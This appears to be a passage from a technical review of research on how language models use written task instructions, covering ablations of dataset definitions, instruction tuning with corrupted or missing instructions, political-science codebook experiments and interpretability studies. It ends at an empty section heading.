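The definitions that GrIPS cut up and that *Prompt Waywardness* used as decoys came from Natural Instructions, a dataset built to test whether instructions help models with new tasks. A small model trained on some of the dataset's tasks more than doubled its score on the others when it received instructions along with the inputs. But a study of the dataset's larger successor found that a program could delete around 60% of the definitions' text without lowering scores. Removing the label information, which lists or explains the permitted answers, lowered scores the most.

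### Instructions written for people

Mishra and colleagues collected instructions that researchers had written for crowdworkers while building nine datasets, mostly for question answering. They split the work into 61 small tasks, such as writing a question about a passage, with 193,000 inputs and answers in all. They sorted each instruction into fields: a title, a one-line command, a definition, things to avoid, points to emphasise, and positive and negative examples with reasons. Independent annotators using these instructions answered 240 items with more than 96% accuracy.

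The main model was BART-base, which has 140 million parameters. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned it on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12, so this was instruction tuning on a small scale. BART wrote out its answers, and they used ROUGE-L to score the word overlap with reference answers. It scored 13 when trained and tested without instructions, and 32 with full instructions. Training on more tasks improved its scores on new tasks only if it had instructions.

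The researchers trained a separate copy of BART on each combination of fields to see which fields helped. In the table, a plus sign means the field was added to the one-line command.

| Instruction | Writing questions | Answering | Classifying | Writing wrong answers | Small edits | Verifying | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 6 | 0 | 21 | 33 | 7 | 13 |
| One-line command | 27 | 22 | 7 | 22 | 34 | 9 | 20 |
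| + definition | 35 | 24 | 50 | 25 | 36 | 7 | 30 |
| + things to avoid | 33 | 24 | 4 | 24 | 58 | 9 | 25 |
| + emphasis | 38 | 23 | 16 | 26 | 49 | 3 | 26 |
| + positive examples | 53 | 22 | 14 | 25 | 17 | 7 | 23 |
| + definition and positive examples | 51 | 23 | 56 | 25 | 37 | 6 | 33 |
| Full instruction | 46 | 25 | 52 | 25 | 35 | 7 | 32 |

(The six scores in the top row average 15.5, not 13, while every other row adds up. The true gain from full instructions may therefore be closer to 16 points than to 19.)

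Different fields helped with different tasks. The definition raised the classification score from 7 to 50 but did little for most other categories. Positive examples nearly doubled the score for writing questions, probably because a model can easily imitate a few sample questions but can't learn the boundary between classes from a few samples. The list of things to avoid helped most with small edits, such as changing a word or two in a question to reverse its answer. ROUGE-L rewards copying in such tasks, so BART may have scored higher just by copying more of the input. None of the fields helped with verification. Each category contains only two test tasks, so these patterns are suggestive at best.

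Removing negative examples from the full instructions raised BART's score from 32 to 35 and GPT-3's from 24 to 44. OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, and Mishra and colleagues did not train it further. Without negative examples, GPT-3 outscored BART, which reverses the paper's comparison, in which BART beat a model over a thousand times its size. Negative examples may have hurt GPT-3 because the wrong answers appear in the prompt in the same format as the right ones, and the model imitated both. People who rated the fields found negative examples useful for some tasks, but otherwise their ratings largely agreed with what helped BART.

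### A definition is worth less when there are examples

The successor dataset, *Super-NaturalInstructions*, has 1,616 tasks. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) reduced the fields to a definition, positive examples and negative examples, with explanations for the examples. They tuned T5 models on the dataset and called them Tk-Instruct. To compare the fields, they trained a 3-billion-parameter version on 757 English tasks and tested it on 119 tasks of other types.

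The model scored 21.2 on ROUGE-L when given only a short label naming the dataset and type of task, and 45.0 when given a definition instead. Two positive examples without a definition gave 49.3, and a definition with two positive examples gave 54.3. Adding negative examples did not change the score, and adding explanations as well lowered it to 52.6.

The definition therefore added about 24 points on its own but only 5 when the model already had two examples. An example also shows much of the information in a definition, such as what the input looks like and how long the answer should be.

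The ability to use a definition also depended on training. Wang and colleagues trained one model only with pairs of examples. When they gave it a definition alone, it scored 22.4, about half the score of the model trained on definitions.

### Deleting one kind of content at a time

A definition in this dataset averages 57 words, and the results above don't show which of them matter. To find out, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, labelled the content of all 876 English definitions by hand. They used eight categories, illustrated here with an invented task about customer messages:

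| Content type | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Input content | You will be given a message from a customer. |
| Additional input content | Some messages contain spelling mistakes. |
| Action content | Decide how urgent the message is. |
| Input mention | "the message", in the sentence above |
| Output content | Your answer should be a single label. |
| Additional output content | Do not add a full stop. |
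| Label list | The labels are "A" and "B". |
| Label definition | "A" means that the customer needs a reply today. |

Three of the researchers labelled the definitions and agreed closely on a shared sample of 150. They then deleted one kind of content from every definition and retrained the models from the same starting point, so that training and test definitions always matched. Yin and colleagues tuned BART-Large (about 400 million parameters), T5-Large (770 million) and T5-XL (3 billion) on the training tasks and tested them on 76 held-out tasks. Every prompt contained two solved examples, even when it had no definition.

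The table gives ROUGE-L scores, averaged over three training runs. The last two columns show T5-XL's scores separately for tasks with a fixed set of labels and tasks that require free text.

| Definition | Text kept | BART-Large | T5-Large | T5-XL | T5-XL, classification | T5-XL, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 40.2 | 47.6 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 41.2 |
| No additional details | 56% | 39.8 | 48.0 | 52.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 |
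| No input descriptions | 67% | 39.8 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 64.9 | 41.9 |
| No label list | 92% | 36.7 | 45.0 | 46.3 | 60.5 | 36.1 |
| No label definitions | 89% | 38.0 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 61.3 | 37.0 |
| No label information | 80% | 37.0 | 43.6 | 43.9 | 55.3 | 35.5 |
| Words in random order | 100% | 39.7 | 45.3 | 48.6 | 64.1 | 37.3 |
| None | 0% | 38.6 | 43.6 | 44.3 | 55.6 | 36.0 |

Label information makes up a fifth of the text in the task definitions, but when it was removed, T5-XL did no better than with no definition at all. On classification tasks, T5-XL then scored only 2 points higher than a rule that picks a permitted label at random. Deleting the additional details removed more than twice as much text but lowered its score by only 1.5 points.

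Yin and colleagues' conclusion that input descriptions are unnecessary holds for the two smaller models, and T5-Large even improved without them. However, T5-XL lost 2 points overall and, on classification tasks, 6 of the 15 points that a full definition added.

Larger models also gained more from a full definition, which added 1.5 points for BART-Large, 4 for T5-Large and 9.4 for T5-XL. Scrambling the words removed 5 of T5-XL's 9.4 points, so that model relied on word order as well as on which words were present. We can learn little from BART-Large's results, because it scored below the random-label rule on classification even with full definitions. Only the two T5 models give a clean comparison of size, and both are very small by current standards.

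Generation tasks have no labels, so deleting label information left their definitions largely unchanged. T5-XL's score on these tasks still fell from 41.2 to 35.5, slightly below its score with no definition. Yin and colleagues leave the cause open. One possible explanation is that models learn during training how much to rely on definitions. If the definitions for classification tasks no longer help, the model may learn to ignore all definitions, including the intact ones. In that case, the low scores without label information don't show that the other 80% of the text is useless to a model trained on full definitions.

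### Why label information may look special

The experiment favours label information because the model also sees two solved examples. These already show what the input looks like and what kind of answer to give, so a definition that repeats this can't add much. But two examples can show at most two labels, and they rarely make clear where the boundary between the labels lies. Yin and colleagues' results therefore show what a definition adds to two examples, and an input description might matter more to a model that has only the definition.

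ROUGE-L also misses some of the ways a model can use a definition. Suppose a definition asks for a question that doesn't use actors' names. ROUGE-L compares the model's question with a reference question, so breaking that rule barely changes the score. Additional output details are often rules of this kind, so a model that followed them all might score about the same as one that ignored them.

Neither point accounts for the effect of label information on classification. That effect was large, and ROUGE-L measures it well because the answers are mostly a word or two long. Yin and colleagues also separated tasks whose labels had appeared in training from tasks with new labels. The figures are changes in ROUGE-L on classification tasks.

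| Deleted | Labels seen in training | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label list | +0.1 | −15.9 |
| Label definitions | −13.2 | −6.1 |

If a model has often answered "yes" or "no", the task definition doesn't need to list those options. It must still explain what "yes" means, since the same word might mean "grammatical" in one task and "toxic" in another. The list matters more when the labels are new, because the model can't otherwise determine which words to output.

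### Shortening definitions automatically

Retraining shows what models can learn from reduced definitions. To find out which words a model uses after training on full definitions, Yin and colleagues also wrote a program that shortens a definition at test time without changing the model's weights. A parser divides the definition into nested phrases. The program works from the largest phrases to the smallest, deleting a phrase if the model does at least as well without it on 100 labelled items from the task.

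The program deleted 59% of the tokens for T5-XL, 66% for T5-Large and 48% for BART-Large. On 100 other items from each task, T5-XL's score rose from 50.3 to 53.1, and the smaller models gained 1 to 2 points. The remaining text was mostly incomplete and unnatural sentences. As with GrIPS, labelled items guided the edits, so the gains don't show that arbitrary cuts would help.

The program kept 80% of the label definitions and 66% of the output content, but only about a third of the input content. It often dropped part of a label list, presumably because the model could guess the missing labels. It even deleted some main verbs, leaving no instruction about what to do. Definitions of generation tasks shrank much more than those of classification tasks.

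The share of text that survives is only a rough measure of what a model uses. The program kept the most text for BART-Large, the model that definitions helped least. If a model ignored its definition entirely, the program should delete nearly all of it. But scores on 100 items fluctuate, and the program keeps any phrase whose deletion lowers the score, even by chance.

### Rewriting definitions as three short fields

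Yin and colleagues suspected that models miss key information because many different people wrote the definitions, each in their own way. They therefore rewrote every definition as a triplet of input, action and output, using their annotations and a parser and correcting the results by hand. One task asks the model to write a question about a story:

| Content of the original definition | Triplet |
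|---|---|
| One sentence: the input is a story in summary form | Input: "a summary of a story" |
| One sentence: the model must write a question that the story answers | Action: "create a question that can be answered from the story" |
| Six more sentences: suggested topics, be specific, avoid pronouns, use characters' names and not actors' names, cover the whole plot | Output: "a question" |

This shortens the definition from 87 words to 17. A person reading the short version would know roughly what to do but would unknowingly break several of the original rules.

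The second remedy was an extra training stage before the main one, which Yin and colleagues call meta-tuning. The model sees two solved examples and has to write one field of the triplet, for instance the action. This gives it practice in connecting examples with descriptions of tasks. On the 119 official test tasks, the two remedies had these effects:

| Model | Full definition | Triplet | Triplet and meta-tuning |
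|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | 40.7 | 43.8 | 44.9 |
| T5-Large | 47.5 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| T5-XL | 54.1 | 55.6 | 56.1 |

The paper's headline improvement of 4.2 points is for BART-Large, the weakest model. T5-XL gained half as much. Yin and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding the key information in ordinary prose, which would make such rewriting less useful as models grow.

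### Do models take only the answer format from a definition?

Yin and colleagues also replaced each definition with a form giving the task's category, type of reasoning, subject area and labels (the allowed answers). T5-XL scored 73.4 on classification with these forms, compared with 70.8 with full definitions. This is the best evidence for the idea that models use only the labels in a definition, but it doesn't test the labels alone, because the category and subject area also give a good deal of information about what to do.

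Other results count against the idea that models need only the permitted words. Deleting the explanations of familiar labels lowered performance by 13 points, even though the labels themselves remained. Definitions also raised T5-XL's score by 5 points on generation tasks, which have no list of answers to extract. It seems more likely that T5-XL took from definitions mainly what the two examples had left unclear. The evidence is too weak to choose between the two explanations for the smaller models, especially BART-Large.

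### Codebooks and newer models

Most of the recent evidence comes from political science, where researchers ask models to sort texts using a codebook, a document that defines each category. A codebook is almost entirely label information, so researchers can test whether models use the explanations or just the category names by comparing a full codebook with a list of the names. The models in the following comparisons were instruction-tuned but not fine-tuned on the task. The scores are versions of F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both wrongly assigned and missed labels.

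He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on classifying news reports about what one political actor did to another. With 15 categories, the average score was 0.457 with category names alone, 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with a richer codebook that added examples and rules for difficult cases. With two categories, cooperation and conflict, the richer codebook only raised the score from 0.893 to 0.914.

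The difference makes sense because some categories are easier to guess from their names than others. Most people can guess what "conflict" covers, but they couldn't tell from the names alone that, under this codebook, a hunger strike counts as a threat if someone announces it, a protest if they carry it out, and yielding if they end it.

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared category names with codebooks on three other collections of political texts, using models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

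| Texts | Mistral-7B, names | Mistral-7B, codebook | Llama-3.3-70B, names | Llama-3.3-70B, codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence in Pakistan | 0.449 | 0.548 | 0.591 | 0.704 |
| Party manifestos | 0.394 | 0.404 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| US protests | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.664 | 0.652 |

The codebook helped considerably with political violence and not at all with protests, where the category names are everyday words such as "rally" and "march". The model with ten times as many parameters gained only slightly more from the codebook than the smaller one. (The manifesto comparison is less clean, because the codebook prompts listed only the 30 most relevant of the 49 categories.)

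More definition text doesn't always improve performance. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) removed parts of the codebook on political violence and tested Mistral-7B on what was left. The full codebook did best, but category names alone did better than names with their basic definitions. Mistral also labelled a sentence about education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from the welfare category. In a more artificial test, Halterman and Keith added a note that a category did not apply to any document that discussed an elephant. Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model both applied the note poorly.

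A definition can also influence a model that doesn't follow it. When Mishra, Gupta and colleagues attached the definitions of political violence to the wrong category names, Mistral-7B chose the name that fit the swapped definitions for 13% of texts, the original name for 21%, and some other category for 65%. The swap plainly affected its answers, but mostly by confusing it. This may be why *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) reports that models rely heavily on definitions, based on the drop in scores when definitions are swapped or corrupted. Such a drop shows that the definitions have some effect, but not that the model applies them as rules.

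Researchers also remove parts of longer prompts that include more than a task definition. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) describes a program that uses a language model to analyse beams. Its prompt includes worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and a list of constraints. With all of these parts, the program was right in at least 99.6% of 500 runs on each of three tasks. The paper removes the parts one at a time and concludes that they all contribute.

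Removing a part and checking whether the answer changes can also be misleading. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses this method on a word problem about how long workers need to finish a puzzle. Removing the requirement to convert the units changed the answer in all five attempts, while removing an instruction to report a smaller number than the one calculated never changed it. Removing the size of the puzzle and the workers' speeds changed the answer in only one of five attempts, even though the problem can't be solved without them. The model usually guessed one hour, which happened to be its original answer.

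## Do models need meaningful instructions during tuning?

To test whether the written instructions used in instruction tuning teach a model to follow instructions, researchers have tuned models on definitions with most of the content removed, on scrambled instructions, and on no instructions at all. These models often do nearly as well as normally tuned ones, and almost always much better than untuned ones.

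That doesn't mean tuned models ignore instructions. Some models in these experiments never saw an instruction during tuning and still followed new ones when tested. They must have got most of that ability from pretraining, and tuning seems mainly to bring it out.

### Definitions cut down to a list of labels

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tuned T5-Large (770 million parameters) on 756 English tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on 119 others. They prepared three versions of every definition:

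| Version | A task about stories | A task about writing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Explains that a story has two possible middles, and asks which one, 1 or 2, makes it implausible | Asks for a question whose answer is a phrase in the given paragraph |
| Simplified | "Label: 1. Label: 2." | Blank |
| Empty | Blank | Blank |

The simplified version keeps only the permitted labels of a classification task. Most free-text tasks have no labels, so their simplified definition is blank. Kung and Peng tuned a separate model on each version and tested it with the same version. Every prompt also contained two solved examples.

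Models tuned on simplified definitions did almost as well as those tuned on the originals, on both classification and generation, with 10 to 800 training items per task. Kung and Peng accept that removing definitions altogether lowers scores, but they attribute this to the loss of information about the output. They also repeated the experiment on T0's training data with a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 60.7 with simplified prompts and 61.9 with the originals.

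The original definitions did have a slight advantage on classification when Kung and Peng used ROUGE-L, which gives credit for partly correct answers. They traced some of this advantage to a task in which the model identifies what a number in a text refers to. For 94% of the test items, the correct answer is "REFERENCE" followed by words from the text. Neither model got any of these exactly right, but the one tuned on original definitions produced "REFERENCE" 55% of the time, against 4% for the other. Kung and Peng suspect this is because the definition repeats the word eight times. However, the definition also gives "REFERENCE" priority over all other answers, so the model may have been following that rule.

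Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about surface wording in *Superfluous Instruction*. They point out that tuning templates often contain expressions typical of one task, and treat these expressions as a source of vulnerabilities in the tuned model.

The near-tie between simplified and original definitions may depend partly on model size. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, removing the explanations of labels hurt T5-XL much more than the smaller T5-Large. Kung and Peng found a small but consistent loss in larger models. They tested two models with 7 billion parameters each, the base model LLaMA and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. These prompts contained one solved example.

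| Model | Definition | Classification, exact match | Generation, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, untuned | original | 4.4 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA, tuned on the training tasks | original | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA, tuned on the training tasks | simplified | 56.6 | 45.8 |
| Alpaca, no further tuning | original | 45.1 | 44.4 |
| Alpaca, no further tuning | simplified | 41.7 | 34.8 |
| Alpaca, tuned on the training tasks | original | 59.3 | 48.7 |
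| Alpaca, tuned on the training tasks | simplified | 56.2 | 45.7 |

Without further tuning, Alpaca lost 9.6 points on generation when the definitions were removed. After Kung and Peng had tuned it on prompts without those definitions, the loss was only 3 points. A model can apparently learn to work from the example alone if its training requires it, but a model tuned with definitions may still use them. Kung and Peng's main experiment, like Yin and colleagues' retraining experiments, can't show how much a normally tuned model relies on its definitions.

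### Wrong examples

Kung and Peng ran a parallel experiment on the solved examples, this time with one example per prompt and the original definitions. They took negative examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, presented them as if they were correct, and called them delusive examples. The dataset's grammar-correction task illustrates the three conditions:

| Examples in training | Input | Output shown as correct |
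|---|---|---|
| Original | The car's wheel are loose. | The car's wheel is loose. |
| Delusive | This way is the way to go. | This way may be the way to go. |
| Empty | – | – |

At test time, all the models received correct examples. The models tuned on delusive examples matched those tuned on correct ones with up to about 50 training items per task, but fell slightly behind at 200.

Delusive examples still contain useful information. The one in the table shows that the input is an English sentence and the output is a lightly edited copy of it, and the definition still specifies what to correct. The model was also trained on 10 or more items per task, all with correct answers, so the information it received about each task was mostly accurate despite the wrong example.

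When Kung and Peng put delusive examples in the test prompts instead, all three models did worse. The losses were mostly in tasks such as completing the analogy "soda : can. water : ?", where the answer is "bottle". Even a model tuned on wrong examples could evidently still learn from the examples in a prompt, whether they helped or misled it.

### How much of the gain could come from guessing?

Before tuning, only 27% of T5-Large's answers on the classification tasks were permitted labels, and 12.8% were exactly right. After tuning on a single item per task, 97% were permitted labels and 43% were right.

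Kung and Peng compared the lightly tuned model with a program that knows the permitted labels and picks one at random without reading the input. The program scored 42.6%, so the model did no better than guessing. When tuned on 200 items per task, the model reached 52%, about 39 points above its score before tuning. Guessing at random among the permitted labels would have produced about 30 of those points.

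The comparison slightly favors the program, because it was given the labels. The test tasks were new, so the model had to find their labels in the prompt, and reading them from the definition counts as using part of it. Still, a score of 43% is no evidence that the model understood what the labels meant.

Format can also hide ability. On the same test tasks, T0 scored only 34% on classification, less than the guesser, because about a third of its answers weren't permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to the permitted labels, it scored 51.3%. The same restriction raised their own model, tuned on 10 items per task, from 44.3% to 47.1%. T0 was therefore the better classifier, although its raw score was 10 points lower. (Its overall score matches the published one for the 11-billion-parameter version, so it was probably also much larger.)

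Guessing explains less of the gain for larger models. LLaMA scored 56.6% on classification even with simplified definitions, about 14 points above the guesser. Those 14 points must have come from the example in the prompt, the form of the input, or similar tasks in training.

### Altering definitions after normal tuning

In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) changed the task definitions only at test time. They used T5 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters, tuned on the full definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions. The changes ranged from deleting or replacing a few words to substituting the definition of a randomly chosen task. In their example, the model has to correct a sentence's grammar but receives a definition about answering questions.

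They scored six categories of task by exact match, including textual entailment (another name for natural language inference), word analogies and the classification of remarks in dialogue. The averages over these categories are as follows:

| Definition at test time | 3B, no examples | 3B, two examples | 11B, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.8 | 52.6 | 59.2 |
| Sentences in random order | 38.2 | 51.7 | 59.3 |
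| Common function words deleted | 31.6 | 51.0 | 53.3 |
| Words in random order | 12.2 | 49.1 | 48.3 |
| Another task's definition | 1–3 | 40.1 | 43.9 |

(The range in the last row covers five of the six categories.)

When the 3-billion-parameter model had another task's definition and no examples, it got almost nothing right. If it had ignored the definition, it would have scored about 40%. The definition therefore determined what it did, whether it attempted the wrong task or only gave its answers in the wrong form.

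Two correct examples made the model much more stable. Gu and colleagues write that a random definition with correct examples mostly does better than a correct definition without examples. But in these six categories, the two conditions averaged about the same (40.1% and 39.8%), and the random definition with examples did better in only three. Its largest advantage was on word analogies, a task that is easier to explain with two examples than with a paragraph.

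Gu and colleagues conclude that on some tasks the tuned model may have learned the pattern of the positive examples instead of the content of the instruction. The effect of the instruction varied by task. When the 11-billion-parameter model had examples but the wrong definition, its ROUGE-L score on grammar correction hardly changed (87.8 to 86.3), although much of that score comes from copying the input. Its accuracy fell from 64.5% to 48.3% on textual entailment and from 63.1% to 38.0% on dialogue classification. The definition matters more for classification tasks like these because examples leave the boundaries between labels unclear.

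The larger model also depended more on the wording of its definition. Shuffling the words lowered its score by about 11 points even with examples, compared with 3.5 for the smaller model. Gu and colleagues mention only occasional drops for the larger model, but the averages suggest it benefited more from the definition, as Yin and colleagues also found for larger models.

### Garbled instructions and newer models

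Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, ran the closest recent experiment to Kung and Peng's. They tuned base versions of Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen-2.5 (7 and 72 billion) on about 123,000 instructions and responses, varying the share of altered instructions from none to all. The alterations included deleting function words, shuffling or replacing a quarter of the words, and adding spelling mistakes.

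The main benchmarks were MMLU, BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and GSM8K. The table gives the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama when the test instructions were intact.

| Tuning of Llama-3.1-70B | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 78.3 | 80.2 |
| Intact instructions | 78.1 | 81.8 | 82.3 |
| Every instruction altered | 78.6 | 81.7 | 82.0 |

The altered instructions did no harm, but this test could hardly have detected any. The prompts contained three to eight solved examples, and the untuned model already scored within 4 points of the tuned ones. For the other three models, no kind of tuning changed the MMLU score by more than 0.2 points. The alterations were also mild. One instruction reads "Rewrite shorter given paragraph in a easier , the to understand form", which is clumsy but understandable.

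In a smaller experiment, Alajrami and colleagues tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama on instructions with fully shuffled words. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives truthful and informative answers, the untuned model scored 33.5%. Tuning raised this to 60.2% with intact instructions and 61.3% with fully shuffled ones. This is better evidence than the main benchmarks because tuning improved the score greatly whether or not the instructions were shuffled. But shuffling keeps all the words, and a reader who saw "paragraph", "rewrite" and "shorter" in any order would know roughly what to do.

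The study's GSM8K results with altered test instructions are not reliable. The untuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen apparently scored 79.9% with all the test instructions intact, 12.5% with a quarter of them altered, and 42.7% with all of them altered. Accuracy should not more than triple as more instructions are altered, so the scoring probably contains an error.

### Tuning on responses alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama-2 and OLMo, on responses without their instructions. They took LIMA, a set of 1,030 instructions with carefully chosen responses, replaced every instruction with an empty string, and updated all of the models' weights on the responses.

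Response tuning shows the model what good responses look like, but nothing in the training data connects a response to a request.

At test time, Hewitt and colleagues gave the models ordinary requests, such as one asking how US states got their names. Another language model compared each response with one from the same base model tuned on LIMA in the usual way. A 50% win rate would mean the two were equally good. The response-tuned models won 43.3% of the time for Llama-2 and 43.7% for OLMo, compared with 2.4% and 4.7% for the untuned models.

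Hewitt and colleagues estimate that slightly fewer than 10% of LIMA responses begin by restating the request, which could have given the models a hint about it. With the restatements removed, OLMo's win rate was 43.3%.

They argue that the base models could already match responses to instructions but gave all good responses too little probability to produce them. To check, they measured how often a model, given a request, assigned a higher probability to its real response than to a good response to a different request. Chance would be 50%. Instruction tuning did not improve the results on this test. The untuned Llama-2 preferred the right response 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%.

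The next experiment kept the instructions but restricted training to one kind of task. The table gives percentage win rates against the model tuned on LIMA in the usual way.

| Tuning data | Items | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| School mathematics problems | 1,000 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems, given their titles | 571 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Short requests for Python code | 374 | 16.9 | 10.4 |
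| Recipes, given the name of the dish | 1,000 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

All the models except the one trained on chess answered most other requests reasonably instead of producing more poems or recipes. The chess model almost always produced chess games. Some habits carried over in the other models too; the one tuned on mathematics often ended unrelated answers with the marker and number that end every solution in its training data.

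Finally, Hewitt and colleagues got the untuned Llama-2 to follow instructions without changing any weights. They multiplied the model's probability for each possible next word by a factor from three handwritten rules, then rescaled the results to add up to 1:

p(word) ∝ p_base(word) × p_rules(word)

The first rule makes the response more likely to end as it gets longer. The second raises or lowers the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts, and the third penalises tokens that the response has already used. Suppose the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.4 and "The" 0.2, and the rules multiply these by 0.1 and 1. The values become 0.04 and 0.2, so the response starts with "The". (One of the real rules does lower the probability of "I", because the base model often began refusals with it.)

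With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing any one rule lowered its win rate to between 10% and 16%. None of the rules depends on what the instruction asks for, so the responses' relevance must have come from the base model.

These results are strong evidence that much of the ability to follow instructions comes from pretraining. That ability may not come from ordinary text alone, because developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues could not be sure that Llama-2's pretraining data contained none, but OLMo's developers had not deliberately included any, and the results for OLMo were similar.

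The experiments provide less evidence about how precisely the models follow instructions. They compared the models with a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about a thousand examples, and many of the requests were everyday questions. A model might answer such questions well and still miss an unusual condition in a long task definition. Pretraining may also cause some of these failures. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* traces its models' bias towards certain kinds of option label to the base models, and finds that the bias persists with larger models, further rounds of instruction tuning and worked examples.

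### How much training, and of which weights?

The amount of data per task seems to affect what tuning teaches. With one item per task, Kung and Peng's model learned the answer format and little else that the test could detect. With 200 items, it beat the guesser by about 9 points, and correct examples began to give better results than delusive ones. Experiments with little tuning data per task may therefore understate how much the content of the prompts matters.

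Mishra and colleagues found that training on more tasks improved performance on new tasks only if the model had instructions. This seems to conflict with the response-tuning results, but the model Mishra and colleagues used was about a fiftieth the size of those Hewitt and colleagues used, and may have had much less ability for tuning to bring out.

In ordinary instruction tuning, the model sees the instruction but learns to predict only the response. *Instruction Tuning with Loss over Instructions* (2024) trains the model to predict the instruction as well. The gain over ordinary tuning tended to be larger when the instructions were long compared with the responses, and when there were fewer training examples. Instructions can evidently be useful training material, although the model might benefit from practice on any relevant text.

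It is hard to tell whether the number of weights trained matters. Hewitt and colleagues updated all of the model's weights, while Alajrami and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Both found that tuning could succeed with missing or damaged instructions, but they used different models, data and tests.

None of these experiments altered the instructions in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own responses and is rewarded for good ones. Kung and Peng list this among the limitations of their study. The omission is important because a reward can depend on whether the response followed the instruction, which pushes the model to use what the instruction says.

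### What tuning changes inside a model

Studies of models' internal workings give a different impression of tuning. *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with instruction-tuned ones, using gradients to estimate how much each word of the prompt influenced each word of the response. It found that tuning helps a model recognise the instruction in a prompt and makes the whole response depend on it.

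In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu and colleagues scored each word of a prompt by combining its influences on the words of the response. The words "Fix grammar errors:", for example, influenced many words throughout a response, while most other words in the prompt had a limited effect. They found that this score correlates strongly with how well the models follow instructions. They also report that tuning leads attention heads, the components that pass information between words, to pick up more relationships involving instruction verbs.

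*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) added an instruction to ordinary sentences and measured how much this changed attention in LLaMA and two tuned versions of it, Alpaca and Vicuna. Attention changed in all three models, especially in the early layers. In the later layers, which have more to do with producing the output, the change faded in LLaMA but grew in the tuned models. A meaningless prefix did not have this effect, so extra text alone does not explain the result in the tuned models.

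These findings contradict the idea that tuning teaches only the answer format. But they fit well with Hewitt and colleagues' results, because LLaMA already responded to instructions before tuning and tuning strengthened the response. They also don't show that this change requires meaningful instructions. Researchers could test this by taking the same measurements on a response-tuned model. If its responses depended on the instruction words as much as the instruction-tuned model's do, the change would not require instructions in the training data.

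An instruction can also affect a model's answer without the model following it. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) traces the paths by which each token of a prompt affects the answer, and reports that the token where the instruction ends plays a crucial role. This suggests that models build a representation of the whole instruction and use that, instead of reacting to separate words.

Models also seem to process instructions and worked examples differently. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) identified the 20 attention heads that contribute most when a Llama model works out a task from an instruction, and the 20 that contribute most when it works from examples. The two sets shared 7 heads in the 3-billion-parameter models and only 4 in the larger ones. The overlap was the same before and after post-training, the stage that includes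 instruction tuning.

If this holds for other models, it limits what we can learn from experiments that include examples in every prompt. Kung and Peng's T5 models could have solved the test tasks mainly through the mechanisms that handle examples. In that case, their scores would be weak evidence of how well the models handled definitions.

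## Why does rewording an instruction change results if its meaning is underused?

Rewording a correct instruction without changing its meaning can lower a model's score by several points, and occasionally by dozens. This is surprising because replacing the instruction with an irrelevant or wrong one often lowers the score only a little, especially when the model also has solved examples.

Both results would follow if models responded mainly to familiar wording and only a little to its meaning. This explanation, surface matching, fits some of the evidence well, but it fails where a small edit reverses an instruction's meaning and the answers change with it. Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording also comes from how testers score the answers.

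### How surface matching could produce both results

Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and nearly every sorting task in its instruction tuning contained the phrase "Pick one category". The phrase now triggers sorting, and the model sorts less reliably without it. The scores below are invented.

| Instruction | Correct task? | Familiar phrase? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
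| Pick one category for this review: positive or negative. | yes | yes | 85 |
| Pick one category for this recipe: positive or negative. | no | yes | 85 |
| Was the critic's verdict positive or negative? | yes | no | 70 |

Rewording an instruction lowers performance by 15 points, while changing its meaning doesn't lower it at all. The model is sensitive to wording for the same reason that it is insensitive to meaning.

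Sensitivity to wording doesn't by itself show that a model is only matching phrases. People reading a second language also make more mistakes when a request is oddly phrased, because they understand it less well. A better test compares a wrong instruction in familiar words with a correct one in unfamiliar words. Another keeps the familiar words but reverses the meaning, which should make no difference to a model that only matches phrases.

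### New wordings from researchers

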